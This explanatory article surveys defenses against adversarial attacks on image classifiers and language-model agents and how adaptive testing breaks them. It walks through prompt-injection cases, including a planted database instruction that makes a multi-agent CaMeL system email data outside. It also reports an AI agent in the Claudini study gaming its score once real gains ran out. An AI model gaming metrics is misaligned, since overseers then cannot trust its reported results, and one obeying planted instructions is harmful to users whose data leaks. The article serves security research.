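Certifying a picture is slow, too. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Because they estimated the probabilities from samples, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with 67% ordinary accuracy had 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the best network had 44% ordinary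 accuracy and 12% certified accuracy. An attacker can also push a picture to a point where the vote is nearly tied and the system declines to answer.

Other researchers limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a certificate without any sampling. *LipNeXt* (January 2026) reported a CIFAR-10 network of this kind with 85.0% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy of 73.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 43.3% at 0.42. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each doubling of the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy.

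When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels, RobustBench lists only one network with proven robustness. That network, from 2020, correctly classifies 44.73% of unaltered pictures and provably classifies 32.24% correctly under any attack within that limit. The leading network gets 73.71% right under attack, more than twice as many, but that figure is based only on the attacks tried so far.

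### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

These proofs rely on a perturbation budget, which text attacks lack. Some researchers therefore stopped trying to recognize prompt injections and instead restricted what the agent can do, so that a successful injection achieves little. Such defenses do not have to detect the attack, as *AutoDojo* points out, but they need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

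The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models and a program that supervises them to carry out requests such as finding some meeting notes and emailing a summary to a colleague.

1. The first model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends one email.
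2. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. The supervising program runs the steps in order and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, for example whether this recipient may see data from this file.

An instruction planted in the notes can spoil the summary but cannot add a second email, because the first model fixed the list of actions before either model read the notes. Knowing the whole design does not help the attacker. If the program contains an "if" statement, the planted text may influence which branch runs, but it cannot add a branch.

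Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly described its performance as comparable. Later tests found larger losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, although the researchers were promoting a competing system, which completed 59. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested a team of agents that each used CaMeL. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

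Most of these failures came from planning too early. An ordinary agent can add a step if it opens a file and finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent has to follow the program it wrote before seeing the file. It also writes that program without seeing an example of each tool's output, so developers must document every tool's output format in advance. Stronger models write better plans, which probably explains why they lose less.

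Attackers have less to exploit when a defense keeps the agent from doing much. In the tests behind *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL stopped the attack but did not finish the user's task in 5,581 cases. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message. The low attack success rate in such cases is weak evidence of how safe CaMeL would be while doing useful work.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compared CaMeL with and without the policies in step 4. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. The same tests also revealed a stranger failure, in which the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the agent wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any tool. This gave control to whoever had written the file.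 CaMeL cannot separate the user's wishes from the attacker's when the user has told the agent to obey a document.

The guarantee also does not carry over from one agent to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a lead agent fetched job applicants' details from a database through one assistant and sent a summary to a colleague through another. All three agents used CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The lead agent treated the text from the database as untrusted data, but pasted it into its request to the second assistant. The second assistant treated the lead agent as its user, so it followed the planted instruction and sent the email. Passing data separately from instructions fixed the vulnerability.

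No attacks succeeded against the corrected version in the wider tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because the tests used existing attacks, which also failed against an undefended GPT-5.5. Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses of this kind. The case for CaMeL therefore depends on its design, which anyone can inspect. That case covers only actions that the user's request does not call for.

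### How much the count is worth

Five studies attacked 52 defenses between them and broke or weakened 50.

| Study | Defenses attacked | Broken or weakened | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Every method in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | 9 | 7 | Every eligible paper accepted at one conference |
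| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 8 | Several kinds of defense against prompt injection |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 | Well-known defenses covering a range of techniques |

This does not mean that 96% of all defenses fail. Researchers who plan to attack a defense have reason to pick one that looks breakable, and they seldom publish failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported every result, so they avoided the second bias but not the first. Picking one defense per idea also distorts the count. If twenty groups publish variations on adversarial training and one publishes an unusual defense, the sample gives both ideas equal weight, even though most of the twenty might survive.

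The two language-model studies overlap slightly, since both include prompt sandwiching. The total also combines defenses that fell to 0% with others that lost only part of what their inventors had claimed. The studies mostly left out proofs and restrictions on agents, so they provide almost no evidence about either.

The 2018 set comes closest to showing how often defenses fail in general. The conference's reviewers had chosen the papers before Athalye and colleagues looked at them, and the team then attacked every one that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The 2017 study was similarly complete but covered only detectors.

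Seven of the nine defenses failed, or 78%. One of the seven was the statistic whose inventors said they had never meant it as a defense, and without it the figure is six out of eight. The two defenses that held were versions of the same method. With only nine papers, even if they were a random sample of all defenses, the true share of failures could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

That is still enough to put the burden of proof on the inventors. If a new defense has no proof and has been tested only by its inventors, a determined outsider will probably lower its reported robustness. An adaptive attack among the inventors' tests should reassure readers less than they might expect, because most of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had already been tested with one. The count does not show how far the reported robustness will fall.

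### Whether anyone attacks this way

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defenses mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Few attackers need a picture that looks identical to a particular original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down, and an attacker free to submit any picture can look for an ordinary photograph that the classifier already gets wrong.

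Carlini and colleagues conceded much of this in their 2019 guide, and added that few people stand to make money by fooling self-driving cars. They still valued the small perturbation budget because it lets researchers state exactly what a defense claims. They also valued it outside security as a way to measure how much machine vision differs from human vision, since networks that match people on ordinary pictures can fall to the accuracy of random guessing after changes that people barely notice.

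Gilmer's objection is about what an attacker may change, not what the attacker knows. Someone can accept it entirely and still want to test defenses against attackers who know them. Defenses also failed against KataGo's opponents and against the people and programs that attacked language models, none of whom were limited by a perturbation budget.

For images, the objection was stronger in 2018 than it is now. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) agree that adversarial pictures had mostly been a curiosity, but argue that this changed once people began asking chatbots to check photographs and compare products. A person who sees one picture while the model sees another has no reason to distrust the answer. In one of their examples, an altered picture led a model to describe a drug that can harm a fetus as generally safe in pregnancy.

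The attackers used plain projected gradient descent on public image-reading networks and relied on transfer to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing anything about how those models worked. Across hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept forbidden images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. The attack alters only the image, not the model's other information, so a model with access to the news will not announce a false death just because someone altered a picture. Still, the attackers succeeded with methods about a decade old and far less knowledge than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes.

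Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, several of them from industry, made a related argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). Their case studies of deployed systems showed attackers succeeding with simple tricks, such as altering company logos on phishing sites so that a detector no longer recognized them. The researchers wanted threat models to include what an attack costs, and they thought security teams had sensible reasons for not prioritizing gradient attacks.

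A company whose detector fails on a cropped logo should fix that first. But attackers can adapt to a defense without computing anything. Spammers did so in the early 2000s by breaking up suspicious words, and contestants did so by trial and error when they beat every challenge in Nasr and colleagues' contest. A long computer search may also need to succeed only once. After one found the ring attack on KataGo, a strong player could repeat the attack by hand.

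#### Raising the price of an attack

Others accept that a defense can be broken but argue that it is still worth having if it makes attacks more expensive. Locks and safes work this way, and so do the best jailbreak safeguards, which FAR.AI rates by the dollar cost of breaking them. Nasr and colleagues don't think a defense counts if breaking it takes only a day on a cluster of processors.

A modest increase in the attacker's work helps more in some situations than in others. PIGuard more than tripled the number of tries that a successful search typically needed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That could matter a good deal if the company closes the attacker's account after a few suspicious messages, but it matters little if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the same system and send only the version that works. If one attack works on many targets, the effort of finding it is also spread over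 all of them.

A claim that a defense makes attacks take more effort needs to be tested, like a claim of robustness, against attackers who know the defense. If a defender times how long an existing attack takes to succeed, the result applies only to attackers who don't know the defense.

### The model as its own attacker

Some AI researchers want to extend the security engineer's assumption from human attackers to the model itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, described the underlying attitude in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. An ordinarily paranoid engineer thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one, for instance by encrypting the file that holds users' passwords. An engineer with a security mindset looks for a design that needs fewer assumptions, such as storing only scrambled versions from which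 the passwords are very hard to recover, so that a stolen file does little harm. Repeatedly patching a defense is much like the first approach, and CaMeL's design is closer to the second.

Yudkowsky thinks AI needs the second attitude because a system that searches hard enough for ways to reach a goal may find gaps in its safeguards, as a human attacker would. It could do this without being hostile, because using a gap may be the easiest way to reach the goal. Tests on a weaker system would not reveal gaps that only a stronger one can find.

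Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the comparison in a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that most kinds of engineering do well without a security mindset, and that cryptography is a poor guide to how machine learning works. More importantly, he said, a bank's attackers exist whatever the bank does, but an AI that looks for holes in its own safeguards exists only if its developers have made one, which alignment research aims to avoid.

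The two agree on more than this suggests. Yudkowsky has also written that developers should aim for a system that never looks for a way around its safeguards, rather than rely on defeating one that does. They disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce the second kind of system without anyone noticing.

In all five studies, and in the attacks on KataGo, outsiders searched for failures, not the defended model itself. The results support Yudkowsky's view that safeguards tend to give way under a determined search, but they don't show whether a trained model would carry out such a search. If it did, Kerckhoffs's assumption would fit unusually well, because the published research used to train a language model may describe how its safeguards work.

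## How testing against informed attackers became a rule

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no one who proposed a defense against adversarial images in 2017 tested it with an attack designed for that defense, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The first two figures come from small samples of ten detectors and nine conference defenses, but the change is too large to be an accident of sampling. Inventors also became more willing to share their code, which Carlini and Wagner could rarely get in 2017 and Tramèr's group got every time in 2020.

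Some of the change came from the attackers' advice. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web page based on a conference talk, Carlini used a toy cipher to explain why stopping existing attacks means little. The cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and everyone knows how to break it by moving the letters back. A designer who changes 13 to 14 defeats the known attack, but the new cipher is no safer, because the attacker will also change 13 to 14.

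Carlini added an argument for readers not persuaded by the cipher example. By then there were more than 200 papers on defenses, and well over half described something that stopped existing attacks, so in his view another such defense would add nothing. He also objected that inventors often compared their own defense's 90% score against old attacks with an older defense's 10% score against an attack tailored to it.

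### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini soon replaced the page with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing defenses. Its nine authors included people from both sides, among them Papernot, who had invented defensive distillation, and Carlini, who had broken it. Carlini and colleagues gave five main pieces of advice, and each one guards against a particular error:

- **State a threat model.** Without one, nobody can put the claim to a test. Inventors who cite security as their reason should describe an attacker who might really exist.
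- **Assume that the attacker knows the defense.** Otherwise a defense gets credit for the attacker's ignorance.
- **Try to break your own defense.** People who have spent months building something are quick to believe that it works, and an attack often fails only because of a mistake in how they ran it. The guide asks them to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend whatever time the best attack requires.
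- **Keep attacks inside the stated threat model.** This rule restrains the attackers, who must not claim to have refuted a promise that the inventors never made.
- **Release the code and the trained model.** A short conference paper cannot describe every detail, and outsiders who have to guess may test the wrong thing. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them.

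The guide also makes many smaller recommendations. Inventors of a defense should not test a network only with the attack they used to train it, because the network may have learned to resist that attack alone. They should report accuracy on ordinary pictures, since a defense can look secure by rejecting everything. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on a defense known to be broken, to check that the attack works.

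Carlini and colleagues worried that readers would use the list as a substitute for thinking, and its first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They pointed out that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all. They also expected future researchers to make different mistakes from those on the list.

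The advice on code has helped less than the experience of Tramèr's group suggests. In 2025 Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers, each on a distinct image defense with public code, for a benchmark called *AutoAdvExBench*. After a few hours' work on each, they could run only 46 of the defenses. Most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers stressed that this did not show the papers were wrong. It does mean that few outsiders would be able to check them.

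### A standard set of attacks

Inventors of defenses who follow the guidelines have to devise a new attack for each defense, and their results are hard to compare because some people are better at devising attacks than others. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs on any suitable classifier without manual tuning.

1. The first attack is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, which avoids the mistake of taking steps too small to cross the budget.
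2. The second runs the same search with a different loss function and aims at particular wrong labels in turn.
3. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. The fourth uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help.

A picture counts as correct only if the network gets it right under all four attacks, so each attack needs to run only on the pictures the network got right under the earlier ones. The fourth attack is included for defenses that make the gradient unreliable.

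Croce and Hein designed the second attack's loss function to avoid the problem that had made defensive distillation look strong. In its basic form it is

$$L(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the first label is correct. The loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or about −0.67. Distillation might make the logits 300, 100 and 0, but the loss would still be −0.67, and the gradient would not round to zero.

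Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the networks' inventors had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Other researchers quickly adopted AutoAttack. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call it the field's de facto gold standard.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, began the same year with AutoAttack as its standard test. It ranks networks by robust accuracy, separately for each dataset and type of budget. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular network, that network is ranked by the lower accuracy. This is why MeanSparse does not lead the CIFAR-10 ranking.

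To keep the comparison fair, the leaderboard's organizers accept only networks whose gradients are not zero almost everywhere, that always give the same output for the same picture, and that don't run an optimization while classifying. These rules exclude most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, such as rounding the pixels, resizing the picture at random and Defense-GAN's search for a similar digit. A standard attack would make such defenses look stronger than they are. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, because its answers depend on random noise.

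### When defenders build around the suite

AutoAttack is adaptive in a limited sense, since it adjusts its step size to the network it is attacking, but nobody redesigns it for each defense. Once people designing defenses know that reviewers will run it, they may choose designs that do well against it, even unintentionally, which makes it another static evaluation for those designs.

Yu and colleagues found an example in defenses that use dummy classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, one for each label. A network with this defense has twenty, because each real label also has a dummy version. The inventors train the network to label an unaltered picture of a cat "cat" and an adversarial one "dummy cat". If "dummy cat" scores highest, the system answers "cat". They wanted to gain robustness without the usual loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

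A dummy-class network meets all three of RobustBench's conditions, but AutoAttack searches for the wrong thing. Suppose an altered picture of a cat gets these logits:

| Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

AutoAttack tries to push the correct label below some other label. By that measure the picture is a great success, since "cat" trails by 5. But the system still answers "cat", because "dummy cat" has the highest score. To fool the system, the attacker has to bring both cat labels below some other label:

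$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0$$

Here $K$ is the number of real labels and $y+K$ is the dummy partner of $y$. In the example the left side is 6 − 2 = 4, so the attack is still far from working.

Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes against both labels at once and gives more weight to whichever is ahead. The weight on the real label is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

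With $c = 2$, close to the best value they found, a real label that leads its partner by 0.5 gets 73% of the weight and its partner 27%. Switching abruptly from one label to the other worked less well, probably because the search then loses its gains on one label while working on the other.

The table shows how three adversarially trained networks with dummy classes performed when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 kinds of object.

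| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, tailored attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first network on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't explain why these differ from the earlier figures, but the gap is about the same size. Against the tailored attack, all three networks do worse on CIFAR-10 than the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Madry and colleagues' original network, although the networks differ in design. The tailored attack also needed little computation, usually overtaking AutoAttack's result within three steps, while AutoAttack takes 4,900.

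Yu and colleagues say such defenses strategically exploit the standard tests. The inventors may not have intended this, since anyone who trained a network this way and ran the recommended tests would have got the same inflated figure. The inventors could have found the problem by asking what an attacker who knew about the dummy labels would do. The loss function that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 against a detector with an extra label would also have given that attacker the right objective.

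### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The dummy-class result supports this claim for fixed attacks, but an AI agent can read about a defense and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defenses when they know how those defenses work. The agent receives a paper describing an image defense and working code for it, and has to produce images that fool it. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the published defenses succeeded 21% of the time. Agents did much better on the simplified ones, with one reaching 75%.

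The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later that year, combined the results of several agents, which together broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. Human researchers had already broken some of the defenses, so an agent might have learned how to break them from its training data. Carlini, Rando and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because giving an agent the paper describing how to break a defense hardly improved its results. These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and today's agents are far more capable.

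*Claudini* (2026) had newer agents invent general methods of attacking language models, rather than an attack on one particular defense. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They repeatedly proposed a method, ran it and used the score to try again, without a person's help. Their best methods beat all the published ones. On the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to prefer the user's request over planted instructions, the best one succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after careful tuning.

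The agents got most of this improvement by combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and they rarely produced a new idea. They did much worse when they started with only one published method. Late in one run, an agent ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score, for instance by trying many random starting points until one happened to do well. This lowered the measured loss but did not help on new test cases.

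*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least survive attacks like these. That is reasonable, because running an agent takes less effort than hiring an expert, and many inventors have tested their defenses with weaker attacks. But a defense may survive only because the agent missed the right idea. The Meta-SecAlign result also doesn't directly contradict the 2020 claim. The agents developed the winning method on unrelated models, without studying Meta-SecAlign, so it was a better general attack, not an adaptive one.

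The 2020 claim now looks wrong in saying that a person must design each attack. Given each defense's paper and code, AI agents have designed attacks on more than a third of a varied set of published defenses. Attackers can use such agents too, so an inventor who skips this test should expect someone else to run it.

### Benchmarks with attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that the researchers who moved on to language models had mostly gone back to testing with fixed lists of attacks. In 2026 several groups tried to make better tests easy to run. *AutoDojo*, from June, turns an adaptive attack on AI agents into a ready-made tool. Five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed injections close to zero on an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use.

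A ready-made adaptive attack has some of the weaknesses of AutoAttack. In October, *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks, so the paper left it out of its adaptive tests and said that this setting would need other attacks. The paper was right not to count AutoDojo's failure as evidence for its defense.

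Researchers also use "adaptive" for two different things. *PIPETTE* (November 2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, calls an attack defense-adaptive if the attacker designs it around a known defense, and iterative-adaptive if the attacker only revises the text after each failure. Its stated goal is to withstand fixed and iterative-adaptive attacks. This is a higher standard than withstanding fixed attacks alone, but lower than Kerckhoffs's.

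*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML conference, tests attackers that revise their text. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds, reading each reply and changing its approach. The defending model does not remember earlier rounds. Attacks succeed 0 to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds, depending on the models.

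Part of that increase may come from making more attempts rather than from adapting. An attacker who makes 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 14% of the time. To measure how much reading the replies helps, the researchers would have to compare these attackers with ones who make 15 attempts without reading them. The result is still a strong reason not to score only the first attempt, because real attackers can try again.

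The benchmark also casts doubt on overall rankings. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker is likely to miss many weaknesses.

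In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built Kerckhoffs's assumption into the rules of a benchmark for agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* places pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. They look like routine notices, but their buttons lead to a page or download that the attacker controls. The attacker knows what the defense looks at, what instructions it has and how it decides, but not the weights of any model. An AI system rewrites the pop-up in up to ten rounds, using the defense's explanations as feedback.

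An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defense raises an alarm. Attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time across ten defense setups for agents given only screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven for agents that also read the page's code. Some of this success is due to the design of the pop-ups rather than adaptation, because a defense that uses only screenshots cannot detect where a button leads.

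### Inventors who attack their own defenses

Many inventors of agent defenses now run such tests themselves. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, gave its automated attacker a description of the defense and a record of which actions it had blocked.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) presents a defense that keeps a separate record of what the user wants, which a judge uses to approve or reject the agent's actions. Before any special training, the system blocked all the original attacks, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including all the ordinary tasks. When the attacker knew the design and wrote text aimed at both the record and the judge, 37.5% of attacks succeeded.

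Testing against informed attackers has also spread beyond jailbreaks and image classifiers to areas such as retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant false answers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense with three layers. The first screens new documents, the second ranks the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different companies.

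The defense reduced the success rate of a published attack on a collection of 2.68 million passages from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then attacked the defense themselves. They left the false claims unchanged but stopped repeating the target question word for word and gave each document a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested got past the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defense. The other two layers barely helped, because they relied on the same poisoned documents. When those documents dominated, the three models agreed with one another almost perfectly and nearly always gave the false answer.

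Mohanty and colleagues used no optimization and had no access to the retrieval system, so their result shows that anyone who reads a description of the defense can beat it. It does not show how badly the defense would do against a stronger attacker.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied an attacker who runs a circuit on the same chip as someone else's image classifier and reconstructs the pictures from tiny changes in the chip's power supply. To counter this, they replaced each pixel value with a similar one that draws a different amount of power. The replacement rule is fixed and public, so an attacker can apply it to training pictures and retrain. Retraining largely defeated the countermeasure, which also reduced the accuracy of the owner's classifier more than the attacker's. Etim and colleagues call the countermeasure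 a preliminary step and recommend a rule that varies at random or with the picture.

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether particular texts were in a system's training data. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) did this using only a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. A rare string becomes its own piece only if it appears often enough in the training text, so rare pieces are clues to what that text contained. Other researchers had proposed removing uncommon pieces or shuffling the order in which the tokenizer builds them up, and had tested both defenses against fixed attacks. Jain, Upman and Gowda let the attacker know which defense was in use and adjust to it. At the vocabulary sizes that companies use, every defense they tested still leaked information. Shuffling failed because the clues did not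 depend on the order of the pieces.

These papers are examples, not a survey, and other fields are further behind. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a trained model to reconstruct recognizable pictures of its training data, such as the faces of people in a private collection. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that testing with adaptive attacks "has not become standard" in research on these attacks. Researchers often test against one published attack with its original settings, even when their defense changes the gradients that the attack follows.

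Smith and colleagues kept the same attack but tried two other loss functions and a search step ten times as large. On one face dataset, this multiplied the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person by between 1.16 and 6.59. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was for one of the defenses with the strongest reported privacy. Matches also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for a model with no defense, so the attack with its original settings was too weak in general. But much of the strongest defenses' apparent advantage had come from the test settings.

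The measured success rate also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to score the same reconstructions from an adversarially trained model. One recognized the person 43.0% of the time and the other 90.1%.

### What companies must do

Researchers test defenses against informed attackers because reviewers and rivals expect it. Official bodies mostly recommend testing rather than require it. NIST, for example, sets standards but does not regulate companies, and its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance.

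The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models by agreement and cannot order a company to submit one. It applies the assumption by building new attacks on safeguards that companies already use. The institute described its automated attack on commercial filters as part of a responsible-disclosure process, which lets defenders respond. It advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a filter that judges one message at a time is unlikely to stop an attacker who sends thousands of variations.

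Companies describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, and mostly choose the attacks themselves. Outsiders also do some testing. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, using methods that reflect the state of the art. But it does not explicitly require testers to know how the safeguards work.
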